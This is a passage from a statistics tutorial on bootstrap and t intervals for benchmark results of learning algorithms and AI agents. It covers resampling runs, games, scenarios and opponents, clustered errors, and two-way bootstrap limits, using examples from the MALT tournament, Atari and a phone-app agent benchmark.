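Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is the multiplier from Student's table. For three runs, the lower percentile is about 0.000007%, but the lowest possible bootstrapped mean is still the worst run's reward. No percentile interval can extend beyond the range of the data, and when results are symmetrically distributed, that range covers the true mean with a probability of only $1-2^{1-n}$. This is 75% for three runs, 87.5% for four, 93.75% for five and 96.9% for six, so with fewer than six runs of one game, no choice of percentiles can reach 95% coverage.

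The table compares the methods for normal results. Its last column assumes that many games contribute equally to the variance.

| Method | One game, 3 runs | One game, 5 runs | Many games, 3 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile interval | 75% | about 85% | 89% |
| Percentile interval, n − 1 draws | 75% | about 88% | 95% |
| Widened percentiles | 75% | below 94% | 95% |
| t interval | 95% | 95% | 95% |

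The bootstrap-t interval does worst of all with three runs of one game. A resample that repeats a single run has an infinite t ratio. The worst run produces an infinitely negative ratio in 3.7% of resamples, and the best run produces an infinitely positive one in another 3.7%. Both shares exceed 2.5%, so the 95% interval is infinite in both directions. A program that silently drops these resamples will return a finite interval, even though the full set gives an infinite one. With four or more runs, the ends are finite if all the results differ, but they can still be unstable.

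For skewed results, Hesterberg also describes a t interval with a correction that needs no resampling:

$$\bar x+\left[\kappa\,(1+2t^2)\pm t\right]\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\text{skewness}}{6\sqrt n}$$

Negative skewness moves both ends of the interval down, towards the long tail. For the five rewards used earlier (0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0), the skewness is −0.63 and the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.96, compared with 0.29 to 1.07 for the ordinary t interval. But an estimate of skewness from five results is very rough, and for algorithm A's clean records it is undefined.

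Agarwal and colleagues propose changing the quantity being estimated instead of the interval. Their interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. It varies much less between small experiments than the median, which needed about 50–100 runs per game on their benchmark before its intervals became reasonably narrow. Jordan and colleagues chose the ordinary mean to include the lower tail, where unreliable algorithms differ from reliable ones. Algorithm A's interquartile mean would be 0.8, as if it never failed. The interquartile mean is sensible for describing typical performance, but it can't replace mean reward when failures matter.

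Adding runs is the only remedy that also uncovers rare failures, and the first few extra runs narrow the interval the most. Relative to the standard deviation, the half-width of a t interval is 2.48 with three runs, 1.24 with five, 0.72 with ten and 0.47 with twenty, so going from three runs to five halves the interval. Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for most of their experiments because their intervals narrowed only slowly beyond five. Ten runs are a reasonable compromise for t intervals but too few for percentile intervals on a single task. An algorithm that fails in 10% of its runs would also still have a 35% chance of showing no failure in ten.

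The number of runs that is practical depends heavily on the task. Tomilin and colleagues simulate thousands of copies of an environment in parallel on one GPU, and a training run of 500 million steps on their robot-arm task took 13 minutes. At that speed, 20 or even 100 runs are practical. When one run takes days, Jordan and colleagues recommend making weaker claims. They advise presenting a ranking from a few seeds as a demonstration of what can happen, and adding experiments on how the algorithm works that are small enough to run many times.

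## Which games the interval speaks for

Extra runs make an estimate more precise only for the games in the experiment. An algorithm that does well on ten games may do badly on an eleventh, and a thousand more runs on the first ten would not reveal it. Whether a bootstrapped interval allows for this depends on the resampling unit, which can be a single run or a game with all its runs.

### Three ways to resample

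Suppose an algorithm plays three games twice each. It earns 0.8 and 0.9 in game A, 0.5 and 0.7 in game B, and 0.1 and 0.3 in game C, for a mean reward of 0.55. Researchers could resample these six rewards in three ways:

- The stratified bootstrap keeps all three games. Within each game, it draws two runs with replacement from that game's own two runs.
- Whole-game resampling draws three games with replacement and copies the runs of each drawn game unchanged.
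- The hierarchical bootstrap also draws three games with replacement, but then redraws two runs within each of them.

| Method | One possible resample | Its mean | Standard error from all resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | A: 0.8, 0.8; B: 0.5, 0.7; C: 0.1, 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.035 |
| Whole-game | A: 0.8, 0.9; C: 0.1, 0.3; C: 0.1, 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.155 |
| Hierarchical | A: 0.9, 0.9; C: 0.1, 0.3; C: 0.3, 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.159 |

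The stratified bootstrap estimates how much the mean would change if the algorithm played the same three games again with new seeds. The large differences between A, B and C don't affect this estimate, because every resample contains each game once. Whole-game resampling instead estimates how much the mean would change with three new games from the same source.

The hierarchical bootstrap is used to answer the same question as whole-game resampling, but it also redraws the runs, which counts their luck twice. Each game's recorded average already contains the luck of its runs, so the averages differ from game to game partly for that reason. The effect of the double counting is small here, but it can be large when runs are noisy and games are similar.

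### More games or more runs

Let $\sigma_G^2$ be the variance of an algorithm's true average reward from game to game, and $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between runs of the same game. With G independently drawn games and r runs of each, the variance of the mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma_G^2}{G}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{Gr}$$

Extra runs of the same games reduce only the second term, while extra games reduce both. The table shows five ways to divide a budget of 100 runs, with $\sigma_G^2$ = 0.04 and $\sigma_R^2$ = 0.05. These values give single runs a standard deviation of 0.3, as used earlier for the MALT study. The bootstrap columns show the square root of each method's average variance estimate.

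| Games × runs | True standard error, new games | Whole-game bootstrap | True standard error, same games | Stratified bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| 1 × 100 | 0.201 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Playing 100 games once each gives a standard error of 0.030 for claims about new games, and playing ten games ten times each gives 0.067. A stratified interval for the second design would use a standard error of about 0.021. If the means are normally distributed, a 95% interval based on that figure would contain the true mean over all such games only 46% of the time.

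Zawadzki and colleagues compare the same two designs in their appendix, 100 matches run once each and ten matches run ten times each, and prove that repeating matches cannot reduce the variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all its pairs. Two runs of different matches have zero covariance because the matches are drawn independently. Two runs of the same match share whatever makes that match easy or hard, so their covariance is zero or positive.

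The example shows by how much. Ten games with ten runs each contain 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 ordered pairs of different runs from the same game, and each pair adds a covariance of 0.04. Dividing the total of 36 by 100² gives 0.0036, exactly the difference between the two variances, 0.0045 and 0.0009. (The appendix calls the design with repeated runs "stratified sampling", which is unrelated to the stratified bootstrap.)

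If each match is run only once, a bootstrap stratified by match gives an interval of zero width, as in the top row of the table. This is correct when both algorithms are deterministic, as when the algorithm called "determined" plays itself and earns the same reward every time in a given game, but it is wrong for Q-learning, which explores at random.

The MALT data therefore can't provide an interval for the mean over exactly these 600 games. Repeating a random 1,000 of the 72,600 matches would fix this and add 1.4% to the number of matches. Half the average squared difference between the first and second runs would estimate $\sigma_R^2$.

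### Fixed games and sampled games

Agarwal and colleagues normally keep the games fixed and resample runs within each one. They suggest resampling the games as well when there are only one or two runs per game, as in their MuZero data, which had one run per Atari game. On 55 Atari games, resampling both games and runs gave much wider intervals than resampling runs alone, because some games are far harder than others.

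Good arguments support treating a curated benchmark as fixed. Nobody drew the Atari games at random from a population of video games, so it is unclear which population a resample of them would represent. A resample of 55 games also leaves out about 20 of them and includes others two or three times, which upsets whatever balance the benchmark's designers intended. When every algorithm plays the same 55 games, the claim that one has a higher mean on those games is clear and useful.

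Researchers usually also want to conclude that an algorithm will do well on games nobody has tried yet, but a stratified interval doesn't include the uncertainty in generalizing to new games. Resampling whole games includes some of that uncertainty, although the resulting interval is only a rough guide if the games are not a random sample.

The MALT games are easier to classify. Random generators produced the instances, so it makes sense to treat them as sampled, but Zawadzki and colleagues chose the thirteen generators. A bootstrap can imitate this design by drawing 100 games with replacement from each of the study's six batches of 100 (the five sizes and the strategically distinct 2×2 games) and keeping together all 22 of an algorithm's rewards from each drawn game.

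Keeping them together matters because rewards from the same game are not independent. Economists face the same problem with pupils from one school or workers from one state, and they call such groups clusters. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for the damage, known as the Moulton factor. If every cluster has M observations and any two observations in a cluster have correlation ρ, the true variance of the mean exceeds the usual estimate by a factor of

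$$1+(M-1)\rho$$

With the variances used above, two rewards from the same game have a correlation of 0.04/0.09, or 0.44. For M = 22 the factor is 10.3, so the standard error of a MALT mean rises from 0.0026 to 0.0084 and the 95% interval from ±0.005 to ±0.016. The intervals from the half-size resamples, at ±0.007, would be less than half as wide as they should be. (The variances are assumed, and the calculation ignores the dependence between rewards earned against the same opponent.)

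Comparing two algorithms on the same games removes part of this problem, since a payoff table with low rewards lowers both means. But some games still suit one algorithm better than the other, and even a small effect of this kind could determine whether the gap of 0.004 between Q-learning and RVσ(t) is statistically significant. If the two algorithms' rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the gap has a z value of 2.4 when all 13,200 differences are independent. A correlation of 0.025 between differences from the same game would reduce z to 1.96, and a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it to 1.1.

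### A test with computer-use tasks

The clearest test of these methods is in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates AI agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. Its benchmark, DigiWorld, has 15 Android apps and 387 scenarios, which are task templates such as sending money to someone. Each scenario can appear in many configurations, with different stored data, visual themes and starting screens. An agent attempts a configuration several times, and each attempt, or rollout, either succeeds or fails. Scenarios correspond to games, and rollouts to runs.

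D'Oro and colleagues average the success rates within each app, then average the results across the 15 apps. They keep the apps fixed and resample scenarios within each app, configurations within each scenario and rollouts within each configuration. To check the intervals, they simulated 200 experiments with 15 apps, 8 scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and 3 rollouts per configuration. They took the size of each source of variation from real evaluations.

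| What the bootstrap redraws | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 17% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% |
| Rollouts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

The 17% is close to what the variance formula predicts. Success rates varied between scenarios of the same app with a standard deviation of about 0.25. With 120 scenarios, this variation contributes 0.25/√120, or 0.023, to the standard error of the overall score. The 9,720 rollouts contribute only about 0.004, and redrawing three rollouts at a time underestimates that contribution. An interval based on rollouts alone should therefore contain the true score roughly a fifth of the time.

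The rise to 56% probably comes mainly from noise in the rollouts, although D'Oro and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about which configurations the agent encounters. They estimate that true success rates varied between configurations with a standard deviation of only 0.05, too little to have much effect on the average of 3,240 configurations. But the observed success rate in each configuration is very noisy because it is based on three rollouts. Redrawing configurations, and then rollouts within them, counts this noise several times, which widens the intervals.

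The same double counting helps the full hierarchical bootstrap reach 95% coverage. Resampling only eight scenarios per app underestimates the variance between scenarios by about an eighth, and the extra rollout noise happens to offset this.

The two errors do not always cancel. In another set of simulations, with ten scenarios per app and much smaller differences between them, intervals from resampling the full hierarchy contained the true value in 100% of experiments. Resampling rollouts alone gave 60% coverage, but the full-hierarchy intervals were five times as wide. When scenarios and configurations did not differ at all, resampling rollouts alone gave 86% coverage, close to the 89% expected from the shrinkage with three runs. Resampling the full hierarchy again gave 100%, with intervals more than four times as wide.

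A simpler method is to resample only the highest level that the claim treats as sampled and keep the data below it unchanged. In the first simulation, this means drawing whole scenarios with all their rollouts. By the same arithmetic, coverage would have been about 93%, with the small shortfall due only to having eight scenarios per app. It also avoids making the interval too wide when scenarios hardly differ.

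The 17% coverage is for claims about new scenarios, so it should not count against the stratified bootstrap in general. Apart from the shrinkage, redrawing rollouts is the right method for a claim about success on the same tasks in the same configurations.

D'Oro and colleagues keep the apps fixed because they regard them as a curated population, not a random sample, and because this gives every app equal weight. In the simulation, success rates ranged from 0.16 to 0.62 across apps. If the rates were evenly spread over that range, treating the apps as sampled would nearly double the standard error, from 0.023 to about 0.045. Treating the scenarios as sampled is sensible because users will ask an agent to do other things in the same apps, though one could argue that the scenarios are also curated, since the benchmark's designers chose them.

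### When there are few games

Whole-game resampling treats each game as one observation, so an experiment with ten games has a sample size of ten, however many runs it contains. With so few games, all the problems of small samples apply again, including percentile intervals that are too narrow.

Economists have studied this situation closely because many of their data sets cover only a few states or regions. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard tests can produce false positives too often when there are five to thirty clusters. If each game counts as a cluster, most benchmarks for learning algorithms fall within that range, including the smaller Atari benchmark with its 26 games.

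No number of clusters is always enough. MacKinnon and colleagues report that 20 can be adequate in very favourable cases and 200 too few in unfavourable ones. The worst cases have one cluster that is much larger than the rest. In a simulation with 201 clusters, one of which held half of all observations, a common test at the 5% level found a difference that didn't exist almost 50% of the time. This can realistically happen in studies of American corporate law, because about half of all US companies are incorporated in Delaware.

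The simplest precaution is to take one average per game and compute a t interval with G − 1 degrees of freedom, which corrects for the small number of games but not for skewed results. Another is the wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron and colleagues introduced. To compare two algorithms, it works like this:

1. Calculate the difference between the algorithms in every game, and the mean of these differences.
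2. Suppose that the true mean difference is zero. For each game, flip a coin and reverse the sign of all its differences if the coin lands on tails.
3. Calculate the new mean, and repeat for many sets of coin flips, or for all $2^G$ of them.
4. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

With five games, there are only 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs. In the earlier paired comparison, algorithm A did better in all five conditions, and the t interval for its lead ran from 0.020 to 0.060. If those conditions were five games, only two patterns, all positive and all negative, would give a mean as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value would be 2/32, or 6.25%. With this method, no result from five games can be significant at the 5% level, while six games can give a p-value as low as 3.1%.

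*The Wild Bootstrap with a “Small” Number of “Large” Clusters*, by Canay, Santos and Shaikh, proves that the method can work with a small, fixed number of clusters. As the clusters grow, the error rate of the version described here does not exceed its nominal level. The error rate of another version, which divides the mean by its estimated standard error, may exceed that level slightly, but by no more than about 0.8 percentage points with eight or more clusters.

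Experiments with games may not meet the conditions for these guarantees. Canay and colleagues assume that dependence within a cluster is weak enough for the errors to average out as the cluster grows, and they note that an effect that differs between clusters violates their assumptions. A game that permanently suits one algorithm has such an effect, because more runs will not average out the advantage. Reversing signs is still valid if the differences between games are independent and symmetric around zero when the algorithms are equally good. It can fail if one algorithm wins most games narrowly but loses a few by a large margin. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for nearly all regressions with clustered data but acknowledge that it sometimes fails.

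The MALT study has plenty of game instances but only thirteen generators, so the sample size for a claim about new kinds of game is thirteen. If an algorithm's average reward varied between generators with a standard deviation of 0.15, a t interval for its mean over new kinds of game would be about ±0.09, and generating another 600 instances from the same generators would hardly change it. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size slightly, to 11.7 generators, because the 2×2 generator supplies a sixth of the games and each of the others about 7%.

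As noted earlier, Q-learning is in the best set for 10 of the 13 generators. If those generators were a random sample of kinds of game, a 95% interval for the share of all kinds where this holds would run from 50% to 92%. This is a Wilson score interval, which D'Oro and colleagues recommend for success rates because it doesn't collapse to a point at 0% or 100%. Zawadzki and colleagues picked the 13 from GAMUT's 35 generators without describing a random draw, so even this wide interval is optimistic.

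### Rescaled scores and extreme games

A mean over games also depends on the scale of each game's rewards. Suppose that algorithms A and B play two games where a random player scores 0:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score of A | 50 | 60 | |
| Raw score of B | 100 | 50 | |
| Score of a typical human | 100 | 10 | |
| Highest possible score | 200 | 100 | |
| A, relative to human | 0.50 | 6.00 | 3.25 |
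| B, relative to human | 1.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| A, relative to maximum | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.425 |
| B, relative to maximum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Algorithm A has the higher mean on the human scale and B has the higher mean on the other, although both scales are applied to the same raw scores. The human scale magnifies differences in game 2 because human players score low there. Bootstrapping cannot show which scale is right, because every resample uses the scale the researcher chose.

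Atari results are usually reported on the human scale, which has no upper limit. Agarwal and colleagues report that DreamerV2 and M-IQN scored above 50 on the game James Bond. In an average over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.91 to the mean, nearly as much as reaching human level on all the others. If whole games were resampled, James Bond would be missing from 36% of the resamples, appear once in 37% and appear at least twice in the rest. The distribution of bootstrapped means would then tend to have separate peaks about 0.9 apart. MacKinnon and colleagues treat several peaks as a sign that the bootstrap distribution is a poor approximation, and note that they can occur when one or two clusters are very different from the others.

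The stratified bootstrap includes James Bond exactly once in every resample, so its interval can be narrow even though the mean depends heavily on one game. A useful check for either method is to leave out each game in turn and recalculate the mean.

No single game can dominate the MALT means, because rewards are rescaled to between 0 and 1 and each of the 600 games can contribute at most 0.0017. But Q-learning leads RVσ(t) by only 0.004, which adds up to 2.4 over 600 games, so a few games could reverse the order. For example, removing three games in which Q-learning earned 1 and RVσ(t) earned 0 throughout would put RVσ(t) ahead.

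Rescaling to a fixed range also has a drawback, because one large payoff can shrink the differences between the others. If a game's payoffs are 0, 5, 6 and 100, they become 0, 0.05, 0.06 and 1. When players rarely reach the highest payoff, choosing well between the other outcomes has almost no effect on an algorithm's mean reward. The same choices would count far more in a game with payoffs of 0, 5, 6 and 7.

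The interquartile mean pools the runs from every game and averages the middle half of the scores, so it tends to leave out an algorithm's best and worst games. Suppose algorithm C scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 on four games, while D scores 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. C has the higher mean, 0.60 against 0.53, but D has the higher interquartile mean, 0.65 against 0.55. D's complete failure on the first game does not affect its interquartile mean, and neither would an improvement there from 0 to 0.5.

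The interquartile mean therefore measures something different, how well an algorithm does on the middle half of its results. The games in that half can differ from one algorithm to another. Agarwal and colleagues also propose the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human level. It counts shortfalls in full but ignores anything above the target, so a score of 50 on James Bond counts no more than a score of 1. They found that the ranking of algorithms on Atari games changed with the measure used.

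When rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is less need for either alternative to the mean. With a target of 1, the optimality gap is 1 minus the mean, so it ranks algorithms the same way. D'Oro and colleagues, whose success rates also lie between 0 and 1, kept the plain mean because trimming the most extreme apps gave nearly the same results.

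## Games crossed with opponents

Whole-game resampling keeps an algorithm's 22 rewards from one MALT game together, but every resample contains the same eleven opponents. It therefore does not account for the dependence among the 1,200 rewards earned against one opponent, which all depend on that opponent's behaviour.

Zawadzki and colleagues found that an algorithm's reward depended substantially on its opponent. The algorithms fictitious play and determined, for example, tended to earn less against themselves and each other than against other algorithms. Rewards from self-play are even more closely linked, because a single match supplies two of the algorithm's rewards and each copy's actions affect what the other earns. The MALT bootstrap drew rewards individually, which treats them as independent.

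### Game effects and opponent effects

Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, studied data with this structure. The main example was film ratings, where each customer rates many films and each film has many customers. For a tournament, Owen's model describes the reward in game i against opponent j as

$$X_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here μ is the true mean reward, $a_i$ is the amount by which game i raises or lowers the algorithm's reward, and $b_j$ is the same for opponent j. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{ij}$, contains random variation between runs and any effect specific to that combination of game and opponent. The terms $a_i$, $b_j$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ have mean zero, are uncorrelated and have variances $\sigma_A^2$, $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, respectively.

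The variance of the mean depends on how often each effect occurs in the data. A game effect enters 22 of the 13,200 rewards, so its weight in the mean is 1/600. An opponent effect enters 1,200 rewards and has a weight of 1/11, while each remainder enters only once. Squaring the weights and adding up the 600 games, 11 opponents and 13,200 remainders gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{600}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{11}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{13{,}200}$$

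Owen calls a bootstrap of single rewards naive. Its variance is the average squared deviation of the rewards divided by 13,200. The average squared deviation equals half the average squared difference between two rewards drawn at random with replacement. Two such rewards come from the same game with probability 1/600, in which case the game effect cancels, and from the same opponent with probability 1/11. On average, the naive bootstrap therefore gives

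$$\frac{1}{13{,}200}\left[\sigma_A^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{600}\right)+\sigma_B^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{11}\right)+\sigma_E^2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{13{,}200}\right)\right]$$

The remainder is almost exactly right, but the contribution of games is 22 times too small and that of opponents is 1,320 times too small. In the Netflix data that Owen analysed, which contain over 100 million ratings, the contribution of films would be about 56,200 times too small.

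The MALT paper does not report these variances, so the following values are only illustrative: 0.03 for games, 0.005 for opponents and 0.055 for the remainder. They add up to 0.09, which keeps the standard deviation of a single reward at 0.3.

| Assumption about a repeat | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|
| All 13,200 rewards are independent | 0.0026 |
| New games, same opponents | 0.0074 |
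| Same games, new opponents | 0.0214 |
| New games and new opponents | 0.0226 |

Opponents account for less than 6% of the variance of a single reward but 89% of the variance of the mean in the last row. For a claim about new games and new opponents, the 13,200 rewards estimate the mean about as precisely as 177 independent rewards would. If the mean is normally distributed, a naive 95% interval would contain the true value about 18% of the time. The extra width from the half-size resamples would raise this to only 25%.

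The formula assumes that the two rewards from the same game and opponent, one for each player role, have unrelated remainders. They may well be related, since an opponent that plays a certain game badly might do so in either role. But even if the two remainders were always identical, the standard error for new games and the same opponents would rise only from 0.0074 to 0.0076.

### What cancels in a comparison

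Pairing two algorithms' rewards cancels the opponent effects they share, as well as the shared game effects. The variance of the mean difference has the same form as before:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\tau_A^2}{600}+\frac{\tau_B^2}{11}+\frac{\tau_E^2}{13{,}200}$$

The variance $\tau_A^2$ measures how much one algorithm's advantage over the other varies between games, $\tau_B^2$ measures how much it varies between opponents, and $\tau_E^2$ measures the remaining variation. An opponent that lowers only the first algorithm's reward adds to $\tau_B^2$, but one that lowers both algorithms' rewards by 0.2 does not.

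Owen's film ratings show how shifts caused by resampling can cancel in a comparison. Sunday ratings averaged 3.616 and Tuesday ratings 3.596, a tiny difference even for a data set of that size. Owen drew ten resamples of customers and films. Each day's resampled averages differed from its original average, but these shifts almost completely cancelled in the difference between the days. The average resampled difference was about eight times its standard deviation, enough to establish a real difference even after allowing for all 21 possible comparisons between days.

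The advantage of Q-learning over RVσ(t) probably varies between opponents. Zawadzki and colleagues compiled a best set for each opponent, as they did for each game generator. Q-learning and RVσ(t) each belonged to eight of the eleven sets. The sets for minimax-Q and minimax-Q-IDR included Q-learning but not RVσ(t), and the reverse was true for AWESOME and meta.

Variation between opponents could easily outweigh Q-learning's lead of 0.004. With eleven opponents, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 2.23, so the standard error of the difference would have to be below 0.0018 for a 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. Variation between opponents would be enough to push the standard error above that if Q-learning's advantage had a standard deviation of more than 0.006 across them. Q-learning's lead of 0.234 over random is much safer, because the standard deviation would have to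 exceed about 0.35, which is very large on a scale from 0 to 1.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, makes a similar distinction. Some models are systematically harsher than others, which shifts the ratings of all responses. The tutorial's "relative error variance" excludes this shift and includes only the components that change the order of the responses.

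### The two-way bootstrap

The two-way bootstrap redraws both games and opponents. Owen named it the pigeonhole bootstrap after a sampling model that Cornfield and Tukey published in 1956. For one algorithm, it works like this:

1. Arrange the rewards in a table with a row for each game and a column for each opponent. In the MALT study, each cell would hold the average of two rewards, one for each player role.
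2. Draw as many rows as there are games, with replacement.
3. Independently draw as many columns as there are opponents, with replacement.
4. Copy the rewards from the cells where the drawn rows and columns cross, and average them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and take the standard deviation or the percentiles of the averages.

Suppose an algorithm plays three games against three opponents, with a mean reward of 0.5:

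| | Opponent X | Opponent Y | Opponent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Game B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Game C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

One resample might contain games A, A and C and opponents X, Z and Z. The reward of 0.4 in game A against Z then appears four times, because both the game and the opponent were drawn twice. The nine rewards in this resample average 0.48. Over all possible resamples, the standard error is 0.135, compared with 0.094 for resampling whole games and 0.080 for resampling single rewards.

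To compare two algorithms, the researcher fills the table with the differences between their rewards and follows the same steps. This keeps the comparison paired by both game and opponent.

### Why no bootstrap is exact

McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, proved that no ordinary bootstrap can correctly estimate the variance of such a mean in every case, even if the table is complete and arbitrarily large. This is because a correct estimate must sometimes be negative, and a bootstrap variance never is.

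For G games and P opponents, the unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{s^2_{\text{games}}}{G}+\frac{s^2_{\text{opponents}}}{P}-\frac{s^2_{\text{remainder}}}{GP}$$

Here $s^2_{\text{games}}$ is the sample variance of the game averages and $s^2_{\text{opponents}}$ is the sample variance of the opponent averages. The remainder affects both sets of averages, so the first two terms each include it once and the third subtracts it once. In the three-by-three example, the estimated standard error is 0.160.

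Suppose there are two games and two opponents, and the algorithm earns 0.2 and 0.8 against them in the first game and 0.8 and 0.2 in the second. It averages 0.5 in each game and against each opponent, so the first two terms are zero. The third term, which is subtracted, is 0.36/4 = 0.09, so the estimated variance is −0.09.

McCullagh's proof has three steps:

- Once the draws have been made, a resampled mean is a weighted sum of the original rewards. The variance over all draws is therefore a quadratic function of the rewards, and it can't be negative.
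- Among quadratic functions that treat all games alike and all opponents alike, every one that approaches the true variance as the table grows can be negative for some tables.
- Treating games or opponents unequally doesn't help. Averaging such a function over every reordering of the table would produce a symmetric one that was never negative and still approached the true variance, which the second step rules out.

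The two-way bootstrap errs because it counts the remainder three times, once through the game averages, once through the opponent averages and once through the individual cells. If neither games nor opponents have any effect, the estimated variance in a large table is close to three times the true variance, and the interval is about 1.73 times as wide as it should be. If game and opponent effects are substantial, the remainder contributes so little to the variance that tripling it hardly matters.

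Having few opponents also causes an error in the other direction. Drawing eleven opponents from eleven gives an estimate of their contribution that is 10/11 of the true value, and drawing a few runs similarly underestimates the contribution of runs. The table shows both errors for the illustrative MALT variances, in millionths.

| Contribution to the variance of the mean | True value | Naive bootstrap | Two-way bootstrap |
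|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 50.0 | 2.3 | 49.9 |
| Opponents | 454.5 | 0.3 | 413.2 |
| Remainder | 4.2 | 4.2 | 11.7 |
| Total | 508.7 | 6.8 | 474.9 |
| Standard error | 0.0226 | 0.0026 | 0.0218 |

In this example, the two-way bootstrap's standard error is about 3% too small, although the method is usually described as conservative. Owen mentions subtracting twice the naive variance to remove the overestimate. With only eleven opponents, that would make an already low estimate even lower.

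The theory is more favourable when there are many games and many opponents. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the two-way bootstrap is valid in large samples for means and many other statistics calculated from the distribution of results.

McCullagh's proof applies only if the draws don't depend on the rewards, so it doesn't rule out methods that inspect the data first. Hounyo and Lin (2026) developed one in *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering*. It estimates how strong the two kinds of effect are, then chooses a version of the wild bootstrap to match. They distinguish five situations and prove that the method works in four of them.

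In the fifth case, Hounyo and Lin prove that no method can be reliable without further assumptions. In this case, game or opponent effects are too weak to dominate the noise but too strong to ignore, and certain games suit certain opponents. A tournament could plausibly be like this. For example, an algorithm might do well against a cooperative opponent in a game that rewards cooperation, but badly if only the game or only the opponent favours cooperation. Their guarantees also require the numbers of rows and columns both to grow without limit, so they offer little reassurance when there are eleven opponents.

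### More than two factors

Some experiments have a third crossed factor, as when researchers might train an algorithm from several seeds and have every trained agent play every game against every opponent. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order*, extend the method to any number of factors by using random weights instead of draws. In each repetition, every seed, game and opponent gets its own weight from a distribution with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Each reward is weighted by the product of its three weights, and the result of the repetition is the weighted mean.

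With $r$ factors, the bootstrap overestimates the remainder by a multiple of roughly $2^r-1$, which is 3 for two factors and 7 for three. This matters little when the effects of individual factors dominate.

Owen and Eckles tested the method on 18 million Facebook comments, with the commenter, the person who shared the link and the link itself as factors. American users wrote longer comments than British users on the website, but shorter ones on mobile phones. Intervals that allowed only for differences between commenters were much narrower than those that allowed for all three factors. Both differences remained significant with the wider intervals, but an analyst who considered only commenters would have greatly overstated the precision of the estimates.

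Owen and Eckles prefer weights of 0 or 2 with equal probability because they make the variance estimate more stable. These weights work poorly for a small opponent pool. With three opponents, all the weights are zero in one repetition out of eight on average, which leaves nothing to average. With eleven, this happens in one repetition out of 2,048. Exponentially distributed weights avoid the problem because they are never zero.

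Changing the weights does not create more opponents. The paper's approximations require that no single game or opponent supply a large share of the data. The most-rated film in the Netflix data supplied 0.2% of the ratings, while each opponent in the MALT study supplies 9% of an algorithm's rewards. Owen and Eckles's general bound allows an error of up to 55% in the opponents' contribution to the variance, although the actual error of ordinary two-way resampling is about 9%.

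### Eleven opponents, or three

In the variance formula, $\sigma_B^2$ is divided only by the number of opponents, so playing more games doesn't reduce that term. The next table uses the illustrative variances to give approximate half-widths of 95% intervals. Each half-width is the standard error multiplied by the Student's t critical value for that number of opponents, which is a slightly cautious choice.

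| Games | Opponents | Rewards | Standard error | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 11 | 13,200 | 0.0226 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 22,000,000 | 0.0213 | 0.048 |
| 2,200 | 3 | 13,200 | 0.0410 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 33 | 13,200 | 0.0175 | 0.036 |

Playing a million games against the same eleven opponents would narrow the interval by only about 5%. Tripling the number of opponents and playing a third as many games would narrow it by more than a quarter, without collecting more rewards. With three opponents, the half-width of 0.18 is almost as large as Q-learning's lead over random.

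A percentile interval from the two-way bootstrap would look more precise than it should. With eleven roughly normal opponent effects its coverage would be about 91%, and with three it would fall to about 75%, for the same reasons as with few runs. (All of this assumes that the opponents represent some wider population, which is doubtful when researchers pick them by hand.)

Benchmarks that use language models as judges have the same problem. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) analyses benchmarks in which several judges score several systems on the same items. Some judges favour particular systems, and only adding judges can reduce the resulting uncertainty. The paper calls the usual response to a noisy evaluation, running more items, "futile" against this component.

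Some evaluations explicitly resample only one of two crossed factors. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) resamples 40 scenarios, keeping both runs of each scenario together, and uses paired intervals for its main comparisons. It treats the judges' combined scores as fixed and reports their reliability separately, so its intervals account for variation across scenarios but not across judges. In a tournament with three opponents, researchers could likewise resample only the games and limit their claims to those opponents.

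### Random-effects models

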